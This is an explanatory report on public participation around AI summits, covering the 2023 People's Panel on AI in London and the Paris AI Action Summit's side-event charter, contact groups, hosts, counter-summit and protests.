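The members first met on Zoom on 25 October for two hours. When the organisers asked them for one word about AI, their answers included "curious", "frightened" and "unsure".

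Members of the People's Panel on AI travelled to London on Tuesday 31 October. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that they heard Nick Clegg, Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith at the Fringe. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, helped them reflect on what they had heard. She also gave the keynote at Coldicutt's Forum that day.

On Wednesday, members of the People's Panel on AI tried out AI tools. Several were surprised when ChatGPT, whose information stopped in January 2022, named Boris Johnson as Prime Minister. According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023), learning about such limits made some members more hopeful. They then spoke one-to-one with scientists at the Hopes and Fears Lab, a project of the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. At a Fringe session on public involvement, they asked the speakers whether the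 discussion should start from "what is good for society" rather than from the technology.

Thursday was about who should do what. The members attended a Fringe session on work and watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary from the day before. They then questioned four expert witnesses, whom Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) named as:

- Katie Arthur of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry behind the summit
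- Martin Tisné of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation
- Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK
- Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work

None of the four came from an AI company. The members heard the industry's arguments mainly from speakers at the Fringe, whom they could ask only occasional questions.

They spent Friday morning agreeing on their recommendations and presented them at 1.30pm in what the organisers called a "verdict" session. The audience could attend in person or online. People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded.

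#### The seven recommendations

Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the list the same day. In short, the members asked for:

1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south taking part
2. a British system of governance in which experts provide evidence and citizens share in the decisions
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at home and at work, covering its risks as well as its benefits
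4. training for people whose work changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into
5. a continuing national conversation about AI, with the Panel kept in being
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency, for instance through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong

The fourth and seventh are the most useful to policymakers because each proposes a mechanism that officials could cost or test. The sixth is so general that almost anyone could accept it. Members were more specific in discussion. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, reported that one of their "red lines" was replacing people in critical roles such as judge or juror.

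#### Funders and advisers

The Mozilla Foundation was the Panel's "anchor funder", alongside the Kavli Centre and the Accelerate Programme, which promotes the use of AI in research. Connected by Data (2024) later reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute funded the independent evaluation. The amounts are not public.

Several of these organisations had more than one role. Mozilla's Birhane briefed the members, and the Kavli Centre ran the Lab they visited. The Ada Lovelace Institute sat on the project's advisory group and funded its evaluation. Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe the members were reviewing, also sat on the advisory group. This is common in small projects put together quickly, and there is no sign that anyone dictated the results. Still, the members learned about AI from a fairly small circle of people, most of whom already favoured more public involvement.

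### What can 11 people show?

The Panel cannot show what share of the public holds a given opinion. If seven of its 11 members had supported a ban on some use of AI, the true level of public support could plausibly have been anywhere from about 31% to 89%, even if the members had been a random sample of the country. They were not a random sample, because the foundation drew them from people who had volunteered twice, first for the list and then for this project. Stratification made the group more varied, but it could not add people who never sign up for such projects.

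The organisers acknowledged that "no one group can speak for the entire public" and that the Panel's members had not agreed on every point. They wrote this in the chapter on the Panel in the AI Fringe's paper, which Connected by Data edited.

A deliberative panel is better suited than a poll to finding out what people think once they have had time to learn and argue. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI*, said it could "dig deeper than polling". Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the advisers, favoured surveys for measuring the attitudes of large numbers of people and deliberation for questions that involve trade-offs. The Panel showed that people with little knowledge of AI can produce usable proposals within a week. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that six weeks was too short to prepare properly, but she was later trying to use "lightning deliberation"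 in other work. Her firm sells such projects, so her approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

The members' conclusions depended partly on what the organisers showed them. In two of their seven recommendations, the members asked for the public say over AI that Connected by Data campaigns for. Connected by Data said in its annual report that it had organised the Panel "to highlight the lack of public input". A panel run by an AI company might have heard different witnesses and put more weight on growth or public services.

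The members' opinions differed in part from those of their hosts. The open letter had criticised the summit for dwelling on remote dangers. In their review of the week, the members asked for more on current harms and the power of technologists, but also for practical safety systems in case AI became a weapon of mass destruction. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration had recognised the importance of AI safety.

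A national panel cannot settle how a particular community should use AI. Tennison and Davies gave the example of predictive policing, which people might accept when it sends patrols to streets with many burglaries but reject when it leads to more stop-and-search in ethnic minority neighbourhoods. They preferred many local discussions to a single larger one.

### The two designs compared

People put themselves forward for the Forum, and the organisers used ticket quotas to balance the mix of attendees. Self-selection favoured those who already cared about AI and had heard of the event, including campaigners with long experience of the harms under discussion. The Panel's lottery brought in people who would probably never have come to the Forum or the Fringe, but the Panel had only 11 members, and they had to learn the subject from scratch.

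At least in its design, the Forum gave participants more influence over the subject matter than the Panel did. The Panel's organisers chose which sessions its members attended and which experts they met, and Milltown and its partners had already set the Fringe programme. Within those limits, the members chose their own priorities, and a professional facilitator and a deadline helped them agree on a common text. The Forum held 18 sessions on different subjects and left no comparable document, which was a serious weakness for anyone trying to influence officials.

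The Panel also had a clearer audience than the Forum, where most of the listeners were other participants. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the Panel's members that their event was the most important one for him to attend that week. techUK then gave them a half-hour slot near the start of its conference on 6 December, just before a keynote from Microsoft, according to its *Update on the AI Fringe People's Panel for AI* (2023). Neither event could have changed the Bletchley Declaration, which governments published the day after the Forum and two days before the Panel's verdict.

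Connected by Data had not planned to keep the Panel going, but the members wanted to continue and met monthly on Zoom. In its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), Connected by Data promised to support these meetings until the end of March and appealed for a sponsor to take over. It also asked the hosts of future summits to run a public panel alongside each summit.

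## How did France decide which Paris side events were official?

A committee of summit organisers checked each application against a short charter. The charter set loose rules on subject matter and stricter ones on the date, the costs and the host's duties after the event. The number of events the committee turned down is unknown.

### The week of 6 to 11 February

The side events came at the end of a six-day programme. On 6 and 7 February the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools, hosted a scientific conference on its campus, and the speakers included Nobel laureates. According to the AI Action Summit's press kit, the cultural weekend included both works by artists who use AI and debates about copyright, heritage and museums.

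The summit itself opened at the Grand Palais on Monday 10 February with a day of talks, round tables and demonstrations. France expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, told deputies in the National Assembly that the building could not hold everyone who wanted to come.

The leaders' plenary was on Tuesday morning. France had planned for partner events to take place elsewhere in Paris at the same time, according to a note that the Council of the EU circulated to delegations the previous November. The largest was a Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus. France Digitale, the start-up association that co-organised it, announced in *Business Day* that over 2,000 people would attend, all by invitation.

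### The Road to the Summit

By then the French organisers had been letting other people use the summit's name for their events for months. About 100 events around the world made up the "Road to the Summit", and the side events of 11 February were formally its last stage.

One early example was a policy forum run in September 2024 by the Partnership on AI, which had also been a partner in the London Fringe. Bouverot attended, and the Partnership's *Road to the France AI Action Summit* describes the forum as an official event in partnership with the French government. The Partnership also had a seat on the summit's steering committee. A much later example was an evening conference at the Sorbonne on 4 February 2025, a week before the leaders met. SCAI, the university's AI centre, advertised it in *ELEVATE, on the road to the Summit for Action on AI*.

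The size of the audiences is unclear. After the summit, the French Foreign Ministry reported that more than 800 researchers, entrepreneurs and creators had contributed to nearly 100 events worldwide. That is about eight per event, so the figure probably covers speakers and organisers. It is also unclear how the summit team chose these events. Anyone could propose one, but there seems to be no published equivalent of the charter for side events.

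### The charter, clause by clause

A copy of the Paris AI Action Summit charter is on the website of the Boston Global Forum, an American think tank, but no version has been found on an official French site. The copy matches the official programme on the date, the five themes and the Business Day, so there is little reason to doubt it is genuine. It may not be the final version, because the organisers reserved the right to amend it.

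#### Theme, date and place

An event had to relate to the summit's five broad themes, which almost any event about AI could do. For example, a workshop on losing control of advanced systems would fit under trust, and a demonstration of recruitment software under work.

The next, narrower clause required events to advance knowledge of AI by promoting new ideas or building consensus "that align with the Summit's objectives". This covered an event's aims as well as its subject. A group that wanted to halt the spread of AI at work could easily meet the first condition but might struggle to meet this one.

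All side events had to take place on 11 February, in or near Paris. Hosts competed with one another for an audience, since a visitor who attended one event in the morning and another in the afternoon would miss nearly all the rest. They also competed with the plenary for senior officials. The charter had separate rules for evening events, which could apply to join a programme running from 6 to 11 February, and for business events, which could apply to join the Business Day.

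#### Participants and entry

The charter required hosts to ensure a mix of sectors and disciplines, with particular attention to gender. It set no quotas, and it did not mention a mix of nationalities even though the summit stressed the needs of poorer countries. Hosts also had to "strive" to make their events accessible to all, and they could not charge for entry.

An official side event could be free to attend but closed to the public. *Shaping the Future of AI Governance*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a half-day at its headquarters that brought together three official side events. The OECD's calendar marked the afternoon "Invitations only". The OECD later put recordings online, so people without an invitation could listen but not ask questions. Either the committee thought this met the accessibility clause or it did not enforce the clause strictly.

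Under another article, events were to encourage engagement and collaboration within the "AI community", a criterion that probably any conference would meet.

#### Costs

Hosts could not count on state support or ticket sales, so they needed money or a free room before they applied. This gave an advantage to companies, universities and international organisations with offices in Paris. The charter did not rule out sponsors, so a host without its own budget could look for a company or foundation to pay.

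Public money went into the day's events despite the clause on state support. The state investment bank Bpifrance and a directorate of the economy ministry were among the Business Day's co-organisers, and one side event took place at the Ministry for the Ecological Transition. In practice, the clause meant that an outside host was not entitled to state support.

#### Application and review

Applicants had to describe the event, its format and who could take part, explain how it met the criteria, and promise to respect the charter. The charter did not provide for outsiders on the committee, set a deadline or scoring method, or give applicants a right to an explanation or appeal. Two similar proposals could have received different answers without either applicant knowing why.

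#### Logo, summary paper and promotion

In return for the logo, hosts had to follow the design rules and submit a paper on the event's results. The charter did not specify the paper's length, its deadline or who would read it, and the organisers did not commit to replying.

Hosts also agreed to promote the summit "and its objectives". Taken literally, this could have turned recognised events into advertising for the French government, but there was no explicit ban on criticism, and at least one recognised event was openly sceptical. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique and six other groups organised an "official side-event" whose programme, *Global AI Governance*, included a discussion of whether civil society had been "successfully and meaningfully involved" in preparing the summit.

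That was a fairly mild challenge from groups that wanted a larger role in the process. An organisation that wanted the summit cancelled could hardly have promised to promote it. The clause is therefore more likely to have discouraged opponents from applying than to have changed what speakers said.

#### Revocation

The organisers could withdraw recognition from a host that broke the charter's principles or its own commitments. The host would lose the logo and its official status, but it could still hold the event, since it was using its own room and money. The threat had little force once the event was over, which made it difficult to enforce the summary paper, due only afterwards. There is no known case of the organisers withdrawing recognition.

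### A small NGO applies

Suppose a four-person NGO in Nairobi wanted to hold a two-hour workshop in Paris on how lenders use AI to assess small farmers. The subject fits public-interest AI, and the NGO could satisfy the clause on diversity by inviting farmers' groups, a bank and some researchers. Its application might well have succeeded.

Paying for the workshop would be harder. If two flights cost €700 each, three hotel nights for two people cost €130 per person per night, and a room, sound equipment and coffee cost €2,000, the total would be €4,180. That is about €84 for each of 50 guests, and the NGO could not charge any of them. Its staff would also need visas, an obstacle Linda Bonyo had described in London, and the charter offered no help with that.

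The NGO would probably do better to join someone else's event. Renaissance Numérique and its partners met at a law firm's offices, and their speakers included the director of the Tech Governance Project, who was to discuss African civil society's role in AI governance. At an event like this, the NGO would pay for one plane ticket instead of a whole event, but it would lose control of the agenda and might get only ten minutes to speak. A Road to the Summit event in Nairobi would have been cheaper still, and the farmers could have attended.

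Computer Says Maybe's *AI Summit Crowdsourcing Calendar*, which grew out of a coordination call for civil society groups, let people add any side event or report launch they knew of, whether or not the French organisers had approved it. For an NGO that mainly wanted to meet other campaigners, a listing there may have been as useful as official recognition.

### How many applications did the committee refuse?

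France published a list of the side events it had recognised, but apparently no list or count of the applications it had refused. The most detailed account of the official list is an abusive personal blog post, Ludditus' *The biggest European IA conference nobody cares about*. The post counts 72 events in a PDF linked from the summit website, plus one in Cannes from 13 to 15 February, and reports that 16 of the 73 had no working link to more information.

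The blog is a weak source, and the Foreign Ministry gives a higher figure of about 100 parallel events in Paris, which may include evening receptions or late additions. If the Cannes entry is correct, the organisers listed at least one event that broke the charter's rule on date and place.

Two other schemes show what the organisers could have disclosed. The Paris Peace Forum, which holds an annual conference on global problems, ran a call for AI projects in the public interest. According to *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025), an international committee chose 50 projects from 770 submissions in 111 countries. The winners included a University of Nairobi project to turn carbon from landfill into energy storage.

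The second scheme was a set of "AI Convergence" challenges, which were competitions and projects that applied AI to unsolved problems. In a joint press release of 29 November 2024, the French Foreign Ministry's summit secretariat and two other government offices listed four selection criteria and required each project to meet at least one. They also gave a timetable, so applicants knew when they would get an answer. Applications closed on 5 December and the committee was to meet the next day, so its review may not have been very thorough.

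| Scheme | Who selected | What successful applicants got | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised side events | Summit team | Official status and the logo | No count of applications or refusals |
| Public-interest projects | International committee | A showcase at the Grand Palais | 770 submissions, 50 accepted |
| AI Convergence challenges | Selection committee | The summit label and publicity | 35 accepted |

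Without the number of side-event applications, it is impossible to tell whether the committee accepted nearly everyone who could pay for a room or refused hundreds of applicants.

### The contact groups

People who could get into one of the summit's five contact groups had a more promising way to influence its results than a side event. From June 2024, these groups, one for each theme, developed proposals for the summit's "deliverables", the projects and commitments that France hoped to announce.

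Each group had a French envoy as its coordinator. Martin Tisné, who had been an expert witness for the People's Panel in London, was responsible for public-interest AI. Other governments shared the leadership, according to Kroet's Euronews article *France's artificial intelligence summit aims to put EU on the map* (2025). Brazil and Morocco led on public-interest AI, Italy on work, the European Commission on innovation and culture, South Korea and the UK on trust, and India and Canada on global governance. A steering committee of governments, international institutions, companies, academics and civil society set the general direction.

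The Foreign Ministry gives a figure of more than 800 participants, but the press kit and a French presidency text dated 7 February, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2025), both give more than 700. In the press kit, 800 is the number of companies and civil society organisations that the organisers consulted, so some of the difference may come from mixing up the two counts.

The group on public-interest AI had more than 200 people and had met three times by the time the press kit came out. The group on trust included more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies, and the group on governance had 70 partners.

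These contact groups were designed to give officials input. Members could comment on a proposal while officials were still working on it, and they had months to return to the subject. The host of a side event had a few hours on the day of the leaders' plenary, followed by a paper.

Access was the main weakness. According to the press kit, the summit website listed the members' names, but it is unclear how they were chosen. Renaissance Numérique wrote that the organisers had "invited" some civil society groups into the core discussions. Others could attend one of five larger civil society meetings, which drew more than 500 organisations in total, or answer an online consultation.

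Just before the summit, *AI Governance* (Lenoir, Galissaire and Lucas, 2025) asked the organisers for more open selection, a duty to respond to contributions, and funding for groups that could not afford to take part. In an accompanying appeal, Renaissance Numérique (2025) complained of "opaque selection processes". Both criticised AI governance in general, including standards bodies and European Commission expert groups, but the three requests apply equally well to the contact groups and the side events.

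*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, a later assessment by the Global Network Initiative, found that the Paris working groups had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted. The Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, had a stake in the question because it wanted a larger role for civil society at these meetings.

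Some organisations used several routes. The Partnership on AI sat on the steering committee, held its own Road to the Summit event and was an official partner in the OECD's side events. The Future Society, a policy group, helped run the online consultation and co-hosted the recognised event at the law firm.

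## Who ran and attended the events around the Paris summit?

Companies, state bodies, international organisations and think tanks ran most of the known events around the Paris summit, usually in their own or borrowed rooms. The largest event drew about 4,000 people. Opponents held a counter-summit in a theatre near the Grand Palais, and students blocked a university building. Most organisers published no attendance figure, and few said who paid.

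Renaissance Numérique (2025) counted at least 70 side events on 11 February. That is well below the Foreign Ministry's figure and close to the blogger's count of the official list, from which the think tank may have taken its number. The nine events below show the range of hosts and formats but are not a random sample.

| Event | Organisers | Venue | Access | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Day | Bpifrance, France Digitale, Numeum, Station F | Station F | Invitation only | About 4,000 |
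| Civil society morning | Renaissance Numérique and six other groups | Law firm's offices | By registration, also online | Nearly 100 |
| Public AI Congress | Public AI Network | École Normale Supérieure | Organisers approved each guest | Unknown |
| Workshop on African engagement | Council of Europe | Its Paris office | Anyone could watch online | Unknown |
| AI and cybersecurity round table | Paris Peace Forum | Hôtel de la Marine | Unclear | Unknown |
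| AI for Development | French development agency, Togo's digital ministry, French foreign ministry | The agency's auditorium | By registration | Unknown |
| Data for Development | Two Indian groups and a European partner | École Normale Supérieure | Unclear | Unknown |
| AI Safety Connect | Its two founders | Unclear | Invitation only | Unknown |
| Counter-summit | Éric Sadin and the journalists' union SNJ | Théâtre de la Concorde | Unclear | Unknown |

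### The Business Day

The Business Day was part of the summit's official programme, although outside organisations helped to run it. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release, lists four lead organisations: the state investment bank Bpifrance, France Digitale, the digital trade association Numeum, and Station F, the campus that the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel opened in 2017. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate supported the day. No budget is publicly available, so the split between state and private money is unknown.

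Station F's director, Roxanne Varza, was also the summit's envoy for innovation and culture, and she openly mentioned both roles in *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F* (Varza, 2025). Given these roles, it is unsurprising that the event came to her campus, though it is unclear how the organisers chose the venue.

Guests needed a specific invitation to the event, and an invitation to the summit was not enough. France Digitale gave its members a code for tickets, which made it easier for founders in the association to get in. *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (Walt, 2025) puts the crowd at about 4,000, roughly double the expected number, and calls the event the week's biggest. *Sommet IA* (Pillaudin, 2025), an article in a French art newspaper, reports about 1,500 guests at the Grand Palais.

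Dozens of French companies set up stands, and executives crowded the main hall hoping to speak to President Macron. For *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit*, Rose (2025) spoke to Rudy Lellouche, whose video company Aive employs 25 people. He said founders heard a lot of words but struggled to work out what help they could get. Macron told the crowd that Europe might end up with the best rules in the world and nothing to regulate.

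La French Tech's *Are you ready for Business Day?* lists six round tables, arranged by sector. The speakers on AI in the workplace all came from companies (Malt, Dust, Photoroom and Wolt). Trade unionists had spoken on the same subject at the counter-summit the day before. The organisers of the Business Day hoped it would lead to contracts and investment in start-ups, but they have not published a count of deals.

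Companies with offices at Station F also ran their own events. Google offered classes with start-up founders, and the cloud company OVHcloud held pitch sessions for ten start-ups. OpenAI hosted a discussion called "AI Economics", and the French labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, gave the closing remarks.

That night OpenAI, Hugging Face and the French start-up H Company held a party with support from the chip company AMD and the software company SAP. Guests needed an invitation from a host or partner, although Varza put a code for 50 places near the end of her post. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, a review of the week by Müller and Spielkamp (2025) for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, opens with a weary reference to "the Big Tech party beats that never stop pounding".

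### Civil society and public AI

On the morning of 11 February, nearly 100 people discussed how civil society could have more say in AI governance at an event run by the think tank Renaissance Numérique. Its partners were The Future Society, Wikimedia France, the campaign group Avaaz, Connected by Data, Digihumanism and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The law firm Racine Avocats hosted and "supported" the event, which may mean that it gave money or only that it provided the venue and refreshments. Charles Bouffier, a partner at the firm, is a member of the think tank.

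In its notice, Connected by Data invited people to register, and they could also take part online, so the figure of nearly 100 may include people who did not come to the law firm.

Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society began with the results of the pre-summit consultation, which more than 11,000 citizens and expert organisations had answered. Renaissance Numérique summed up what they expected of governments and companies as "constructive vigilance". Sarah Andrew of Avaaz described cases in which AI had harmed people. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, explained how such assessments could hold them to account. The think tank then presented an appeal, signed by more than 80 experts, for better inclusion of civil society.

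Participants spent the rest of the morning on a "wish list" for future summits. Renaissance Numérique had asked them to consider what had kept them from meaningful involvement in the past and what they would change if they had one wish. Three days later, it promised to publish the list soon and send it to the press and the organisers of the next summit. By then, about 30 civil society experts had met again at a "Recovery Brunch" organised by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Society Institute, where they discussed how to work together more effectively.

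Renaissance Numérique also held an event that evening with the think tank Impact AI, at another law firm, August Debouzy. The subject was what AI evaluation could learn from aviation, nuclear energy and genome editing. The former prime minister Bernard Cazeneuve gave a keynote, and Yoshua Bengio presented the international report on AI safety. The panel included Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, an OECD deputy director and the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The morning's programme had included no serving officials. Evaluation may have been closer to officials' daily work, and they were also more likely to be free in the evening.

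The Public AI Congress brought together people who build AI with public money or for public use. Seven organisations, including Open Future, the British think tank Chatham House and the digital rights group Public Knowledge, ran it as the Public AI Network. According to the network's *Public AI Congress*, the 90-minute meeting took place at the École Normale Supérieure. The speakers came from bodies such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, AI Sweden and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

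The Congress was an official side event, but people had to apply and be approved to attend. Its organisers wanted participants to agree on shared problems and next steps. They named no funder on the event page, and no statement of what participants agreed has been found.

State bodies ran some of the participation events. On 7 February two French advisory bodies, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council and the National Digital Council, held a morning on how citizens could influence AI. All speakers took part from the floor as equals, though the organisers had asked some in advance to contribute. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, attended. The resulting report, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne*, gives one of its aims as widening the summit and making citizens' voices heard.

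### Events about Africa and India

The Council of Europe's workshop on African engagement followed a signing ceremony for its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) announced that people could watch both online, in English and French. This allowed people in Africa who could not get a visa or pay for a flight to follow the workshop, though not necessarily to speak in it. The announcement gave neither a guest list nor a budget. The organisation used its own office, so it probably did not pay for a venue.

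The Paris Peace Forum had a busier schedule, with seven events between 9 and 11 February. Four of them concerned Africa or development, and three of those four were closed to the public:

- a 45-minute discussion of AI in Africa, held inside the Grand Palais with the World Economic Forum and the French-African Foundation
- a meeting of ministers from Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries
- a dinner on fake news in Africa at the Cercle de l'Union Interalliée, a private club

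The Paris Peace Forum described the dinner as "exclusive, invitation-only". The dinner's co-hosts included the publisher Jeune Afrique Media Group and Concerto, a public affairs firm. It followed the Chatham House rule, which lets guests repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Ministers can therefore speak more freely, but outsiders cannot tell which governments took part or what they proposed.

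The exception was "AI for Development", which people could register for. France's development agency, AFD, organised it with Togo's digital ministry and the French foreign ministry (AFD, 2026). Start-ups presented uses of AI in fields such as health and farming, and a panel followed.

The Forum's other meetings had partners from business and technology. The Boston Consulting Group co-organised a reception at a mansion near the Grand Palais on the eve of the summit. The Forum and everyone.AI, a group concerned with AI and child development, launched a coalition to draw up guidelines on children's use of AI. At the Hôtel de la Marine, officials, companies and researchers discussed cybersecurity for 90 minutes. *The Forum's Program*, from the Paris Peace Forum, says this discussion informed the Forum's international work but names no document that came out of it.

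The Centre of Policy Research and Governance (CPRG), an Indian think tank, held "Data for Development" at the École Normale Supérieure in partnership with AI4India and the Center for Indo-European Cooperation. AI4India held a pre-summit event in Delhi a year later. PTI's *Factors preventing emerging economies from developing AI ecosystems discussed* (2025) describes three panels, on economic growth, control over data, and the effects of AI on less skilled workers. One speaker was Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's IT ministry and the chief executive of IndiaAI, which later approved events for the New Delhi summit.

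News reports of the event are largely based on the organisers' own statements, and some of the publicity is hard to rely on. LatestLY's *India's Data for AI agenda shows way forward from Paris summit* (2025) listed "heads of state" among the participants but named none, and none appears among the speakers. It also reported an idea from the discussion to give people and organisations a share in the commercial success of AI models that use their data.

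CPRG's claim to be unique has also changed. ANI's *India AI at Paris* (2025), published just before the event, described CPRG and AI4India as the only non-governmental organisations from India with an official side event. ANI's *CPRG to Host Dialogues on AI Impact on Employability, Education and Governance* (2026) described CPRG alone as "the only Indian non-governmental organisation" to have hosted one. Both versions appear to come from the organisers. Checking them would require the full official list of side events and the nationality of every co-host.

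India's government also held an official side event, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*. The Office ran it at Sciences Po, a Paris university, with IndiaAI and the Indian Institute of Science. This does not contradict CPRG's claim, since neither the Office nor IndiaAI is an NGO. The round table took place on 10 February, although the charter reserved side events for the next day, which shows that the organisers could be flexible about dates.

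### AI safety gatherings

AI Safety Connect ran from early afternoon until 10.30pm on Sunday 9 February. The OECD listed it as invitation-only, with panels on international cooperation, coordination between national AI safety institutes, and safety at the companies building the most advanced models. According to the directory site Populer, Cyrus Hodes founded the series with Nicolas Miailhe. Miailhe had led The Future Society and now ran PRISM Eval, a Paris AI start-up.

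The meeting's main product was GRASP, an online catalogue of tools for dealing with AI risks. ITEdgeNews' *GRASP launch world's first AI safety solutions platform* (2025) reported that a public policy school in Dubai, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, launched it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Hodes was a fellow at the school, so he was giving a platform to his own institution's project. It is unclear whether the school or the Institute also paid for the meeting.

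AI Safety Connect met again in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Electronics Media named the UN missions of Singapore and Canada among the co-hosts, which suggests governments had come to value the series.

People without an invitation could register for a smaller, two-hour event the same afternoon on the future of AI safety institutes. ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, and Rice University in the United States helped to organise it. Its invitation listed Rice's Paris centre as the venue and offered online access.

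Scientists held their own meetings on 6 and 7 February, at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### The counter-summit

The philosopher Éric Sadin conceived the counter-summit and organised it with Éric Barbier, a newspaper journalist who leads on generative AI for the journalists' union SNJ. Sadin expected the official meeting to be a "gigantic propaganda fest". He wrote in Green Left that the union's support had been decisive. The union may have contributed money, staff or publicity, and it is unclear who paid for the theatre.

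Pillaudin dates the event to 10 and 11 February, but a photo caption in the same article mentions only Monday 10 February. The Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices announced it for that Monday afternoon only. Nineteen organisations signed the Intersyndicale's statement of support, including groups of translators, screenwriters, composers, photographers and game designers.

Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) announced about 20 speakers, among them Anne Hidalgo, then the mayor of Paris, and the actor Vincent Elbaz. Pillaudin later reported about 30 speakers, including Elbaz, but it is unclear whether Hidalgo came. There is also no audience figure.

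Many of the speakers described changes in their own work. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) quoted Sandrine Larizza, a union representative at France Travail, the public employment service, as saying that generative AI now answered jobseekers' emails with long lists of poor subcontracting jobs. Marie Vairon, who leads a postal workers' union, said around 40 AI projects were being tested with postal workers. The postal bank already had a chatbot that handled about 300,000 calls a month.

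Others were less opposed to AI itself. Stéphanie de Vanssay of the teachers' union UNSA accepted that pupils were using it "whether we like it or not" and wanted schools to explain how and why. Elbaz said scripts partly written by ChatGPT were circulating in the film industry, and acknowledged acting in films that used AI for some scenes.

Sadin wanted each profession to draw up a charter of minimum demands, because he had little faith in lawmakers. He disagreed with the organisations that collect royalties for artists, which were asking for payment when AI companies used artists' work. He thought accepting payment meant accepting machines that took over creative work. The artists' groups behind the event objected to the "pillage" of their works, a complaint that payment might partly satisfy. It is unclear whether any profession adopted a charter as a result of the meeting.

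Sadin's complaint that the summit ignored education was only partly fair. Education was not one of the five official themes, but the French education ministry held a conference on AI in schools on 7 February, which people could attend in person or watch online.

### Street protests

The Assemblée Générale Anti-Industrielle Parisienne (AGAIP), a student and activist group opposed to industrial technology, blocked a building of the social science university EHESS on the morning of 7 February. AGAIP (2025) said it wanted to stop classes that celebrated technology and start a debate with students. Its larger demand was an end to industrial development. It also called a rally outside the Grand Palais for 2pm on Sunday 9 February. The number of people at either protest is unknown.

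PauseAI, a volunteer group, wants to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than today's until developers can make them safely. It listed protests in 18 places between 7 and 11 February, including Paris, Kinshasa and Melbourne. In *Next International Protest*, the group complained that the summit's agenda gave too little time to safety, and it asked delegates to work on treaties and on international bodies to enforce them.

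Valentine Jones reported in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* that about 20 people joined the London protest in Parliament Square. The Paris protest may have been larger because the summit was there, but no count is available.

Hiatus, the coalition initiated by La Quadrature du Net, also began its public campaign that week. Its founding manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025), accused the government of serving technology companies and objected to the spread of AI through public services and workplaces. The coalition promised joint action over the following months, so it was using the summit's publicity to start a longer campaign.

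### Who could afford to host?

Most hosts used their own venue or one belonging to a contact. The OECD, the Council of Europe and AFD used their own buildings. Finland's embassy held a conference on technological independence with the Finnish prime minister as a speaker. The French government held its Forum for Sustainable AI in a ministry building, the Hôtel de Roquelaure. The forum's press pack, *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), announced an international coalition on the environmental effects of AI, one of the more concrete results of any side event.

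Organisations without premises in Paris could still take part if they had contacts who would host them. The École Normale Supérieure hosted both CPRG's panels and the Public AI Congress. Renaissance Numérique held events at two law firms on the same day, and ITS Rio met at the Paris centre of a Texan university.

The non-governmental hosts from the Global South in this sample were CPRG and AI4India from India and ITS Rio from Brazil. India co-chaired the summit and Brazil helped lead a contact group, so organisations in those countries may have had better access to information and partners. African governments and intergovernmental bodies were among the organisers, but no independent African NGO in the sample was a lead host. Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project spoke at the civil society morning.

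### Which events were closed?

Several of the most exclusive gatherings may never have sought official recognition, in which case the charter's promise to strive for accessibility did not apply to them. One was a breakfast at the National Assembly on 11 February, organised by the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, which funds advanced research. About 40 American and French entrepreneurs and financiers discussed why Europe had fewer large technology companies. The rules for side events did not cover the Business Day, because it was part of the official programme.

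The Public AI Congress was an official side event, so requiring the host's approval for each guest is as hard to reconcile with the charter as the OECD's invitation-only afternoon. A small room or a specialised subject can justify limiting numbers, but approving each guest also lets the host choose the audience. The civil society morning avoided that problem by filling the room through first-come registration and offering online access.

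The Smart Africa meeting is less clearly a side event. The Paris Peace Forum called it a "side event", but may have used the term loosely for a private meeting between ministers.

Adding up the attendance figures, where they exist, would overstate how many people took part, because a fairly small group of specialists could make up the audience at several events in one day. Renaissance Numérique was present at five events on 11 February, including the two it organised. OECD deputy director Audrey Plonk spoke on its evening panel and at the Finnish embassy.

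### Where were officials present?

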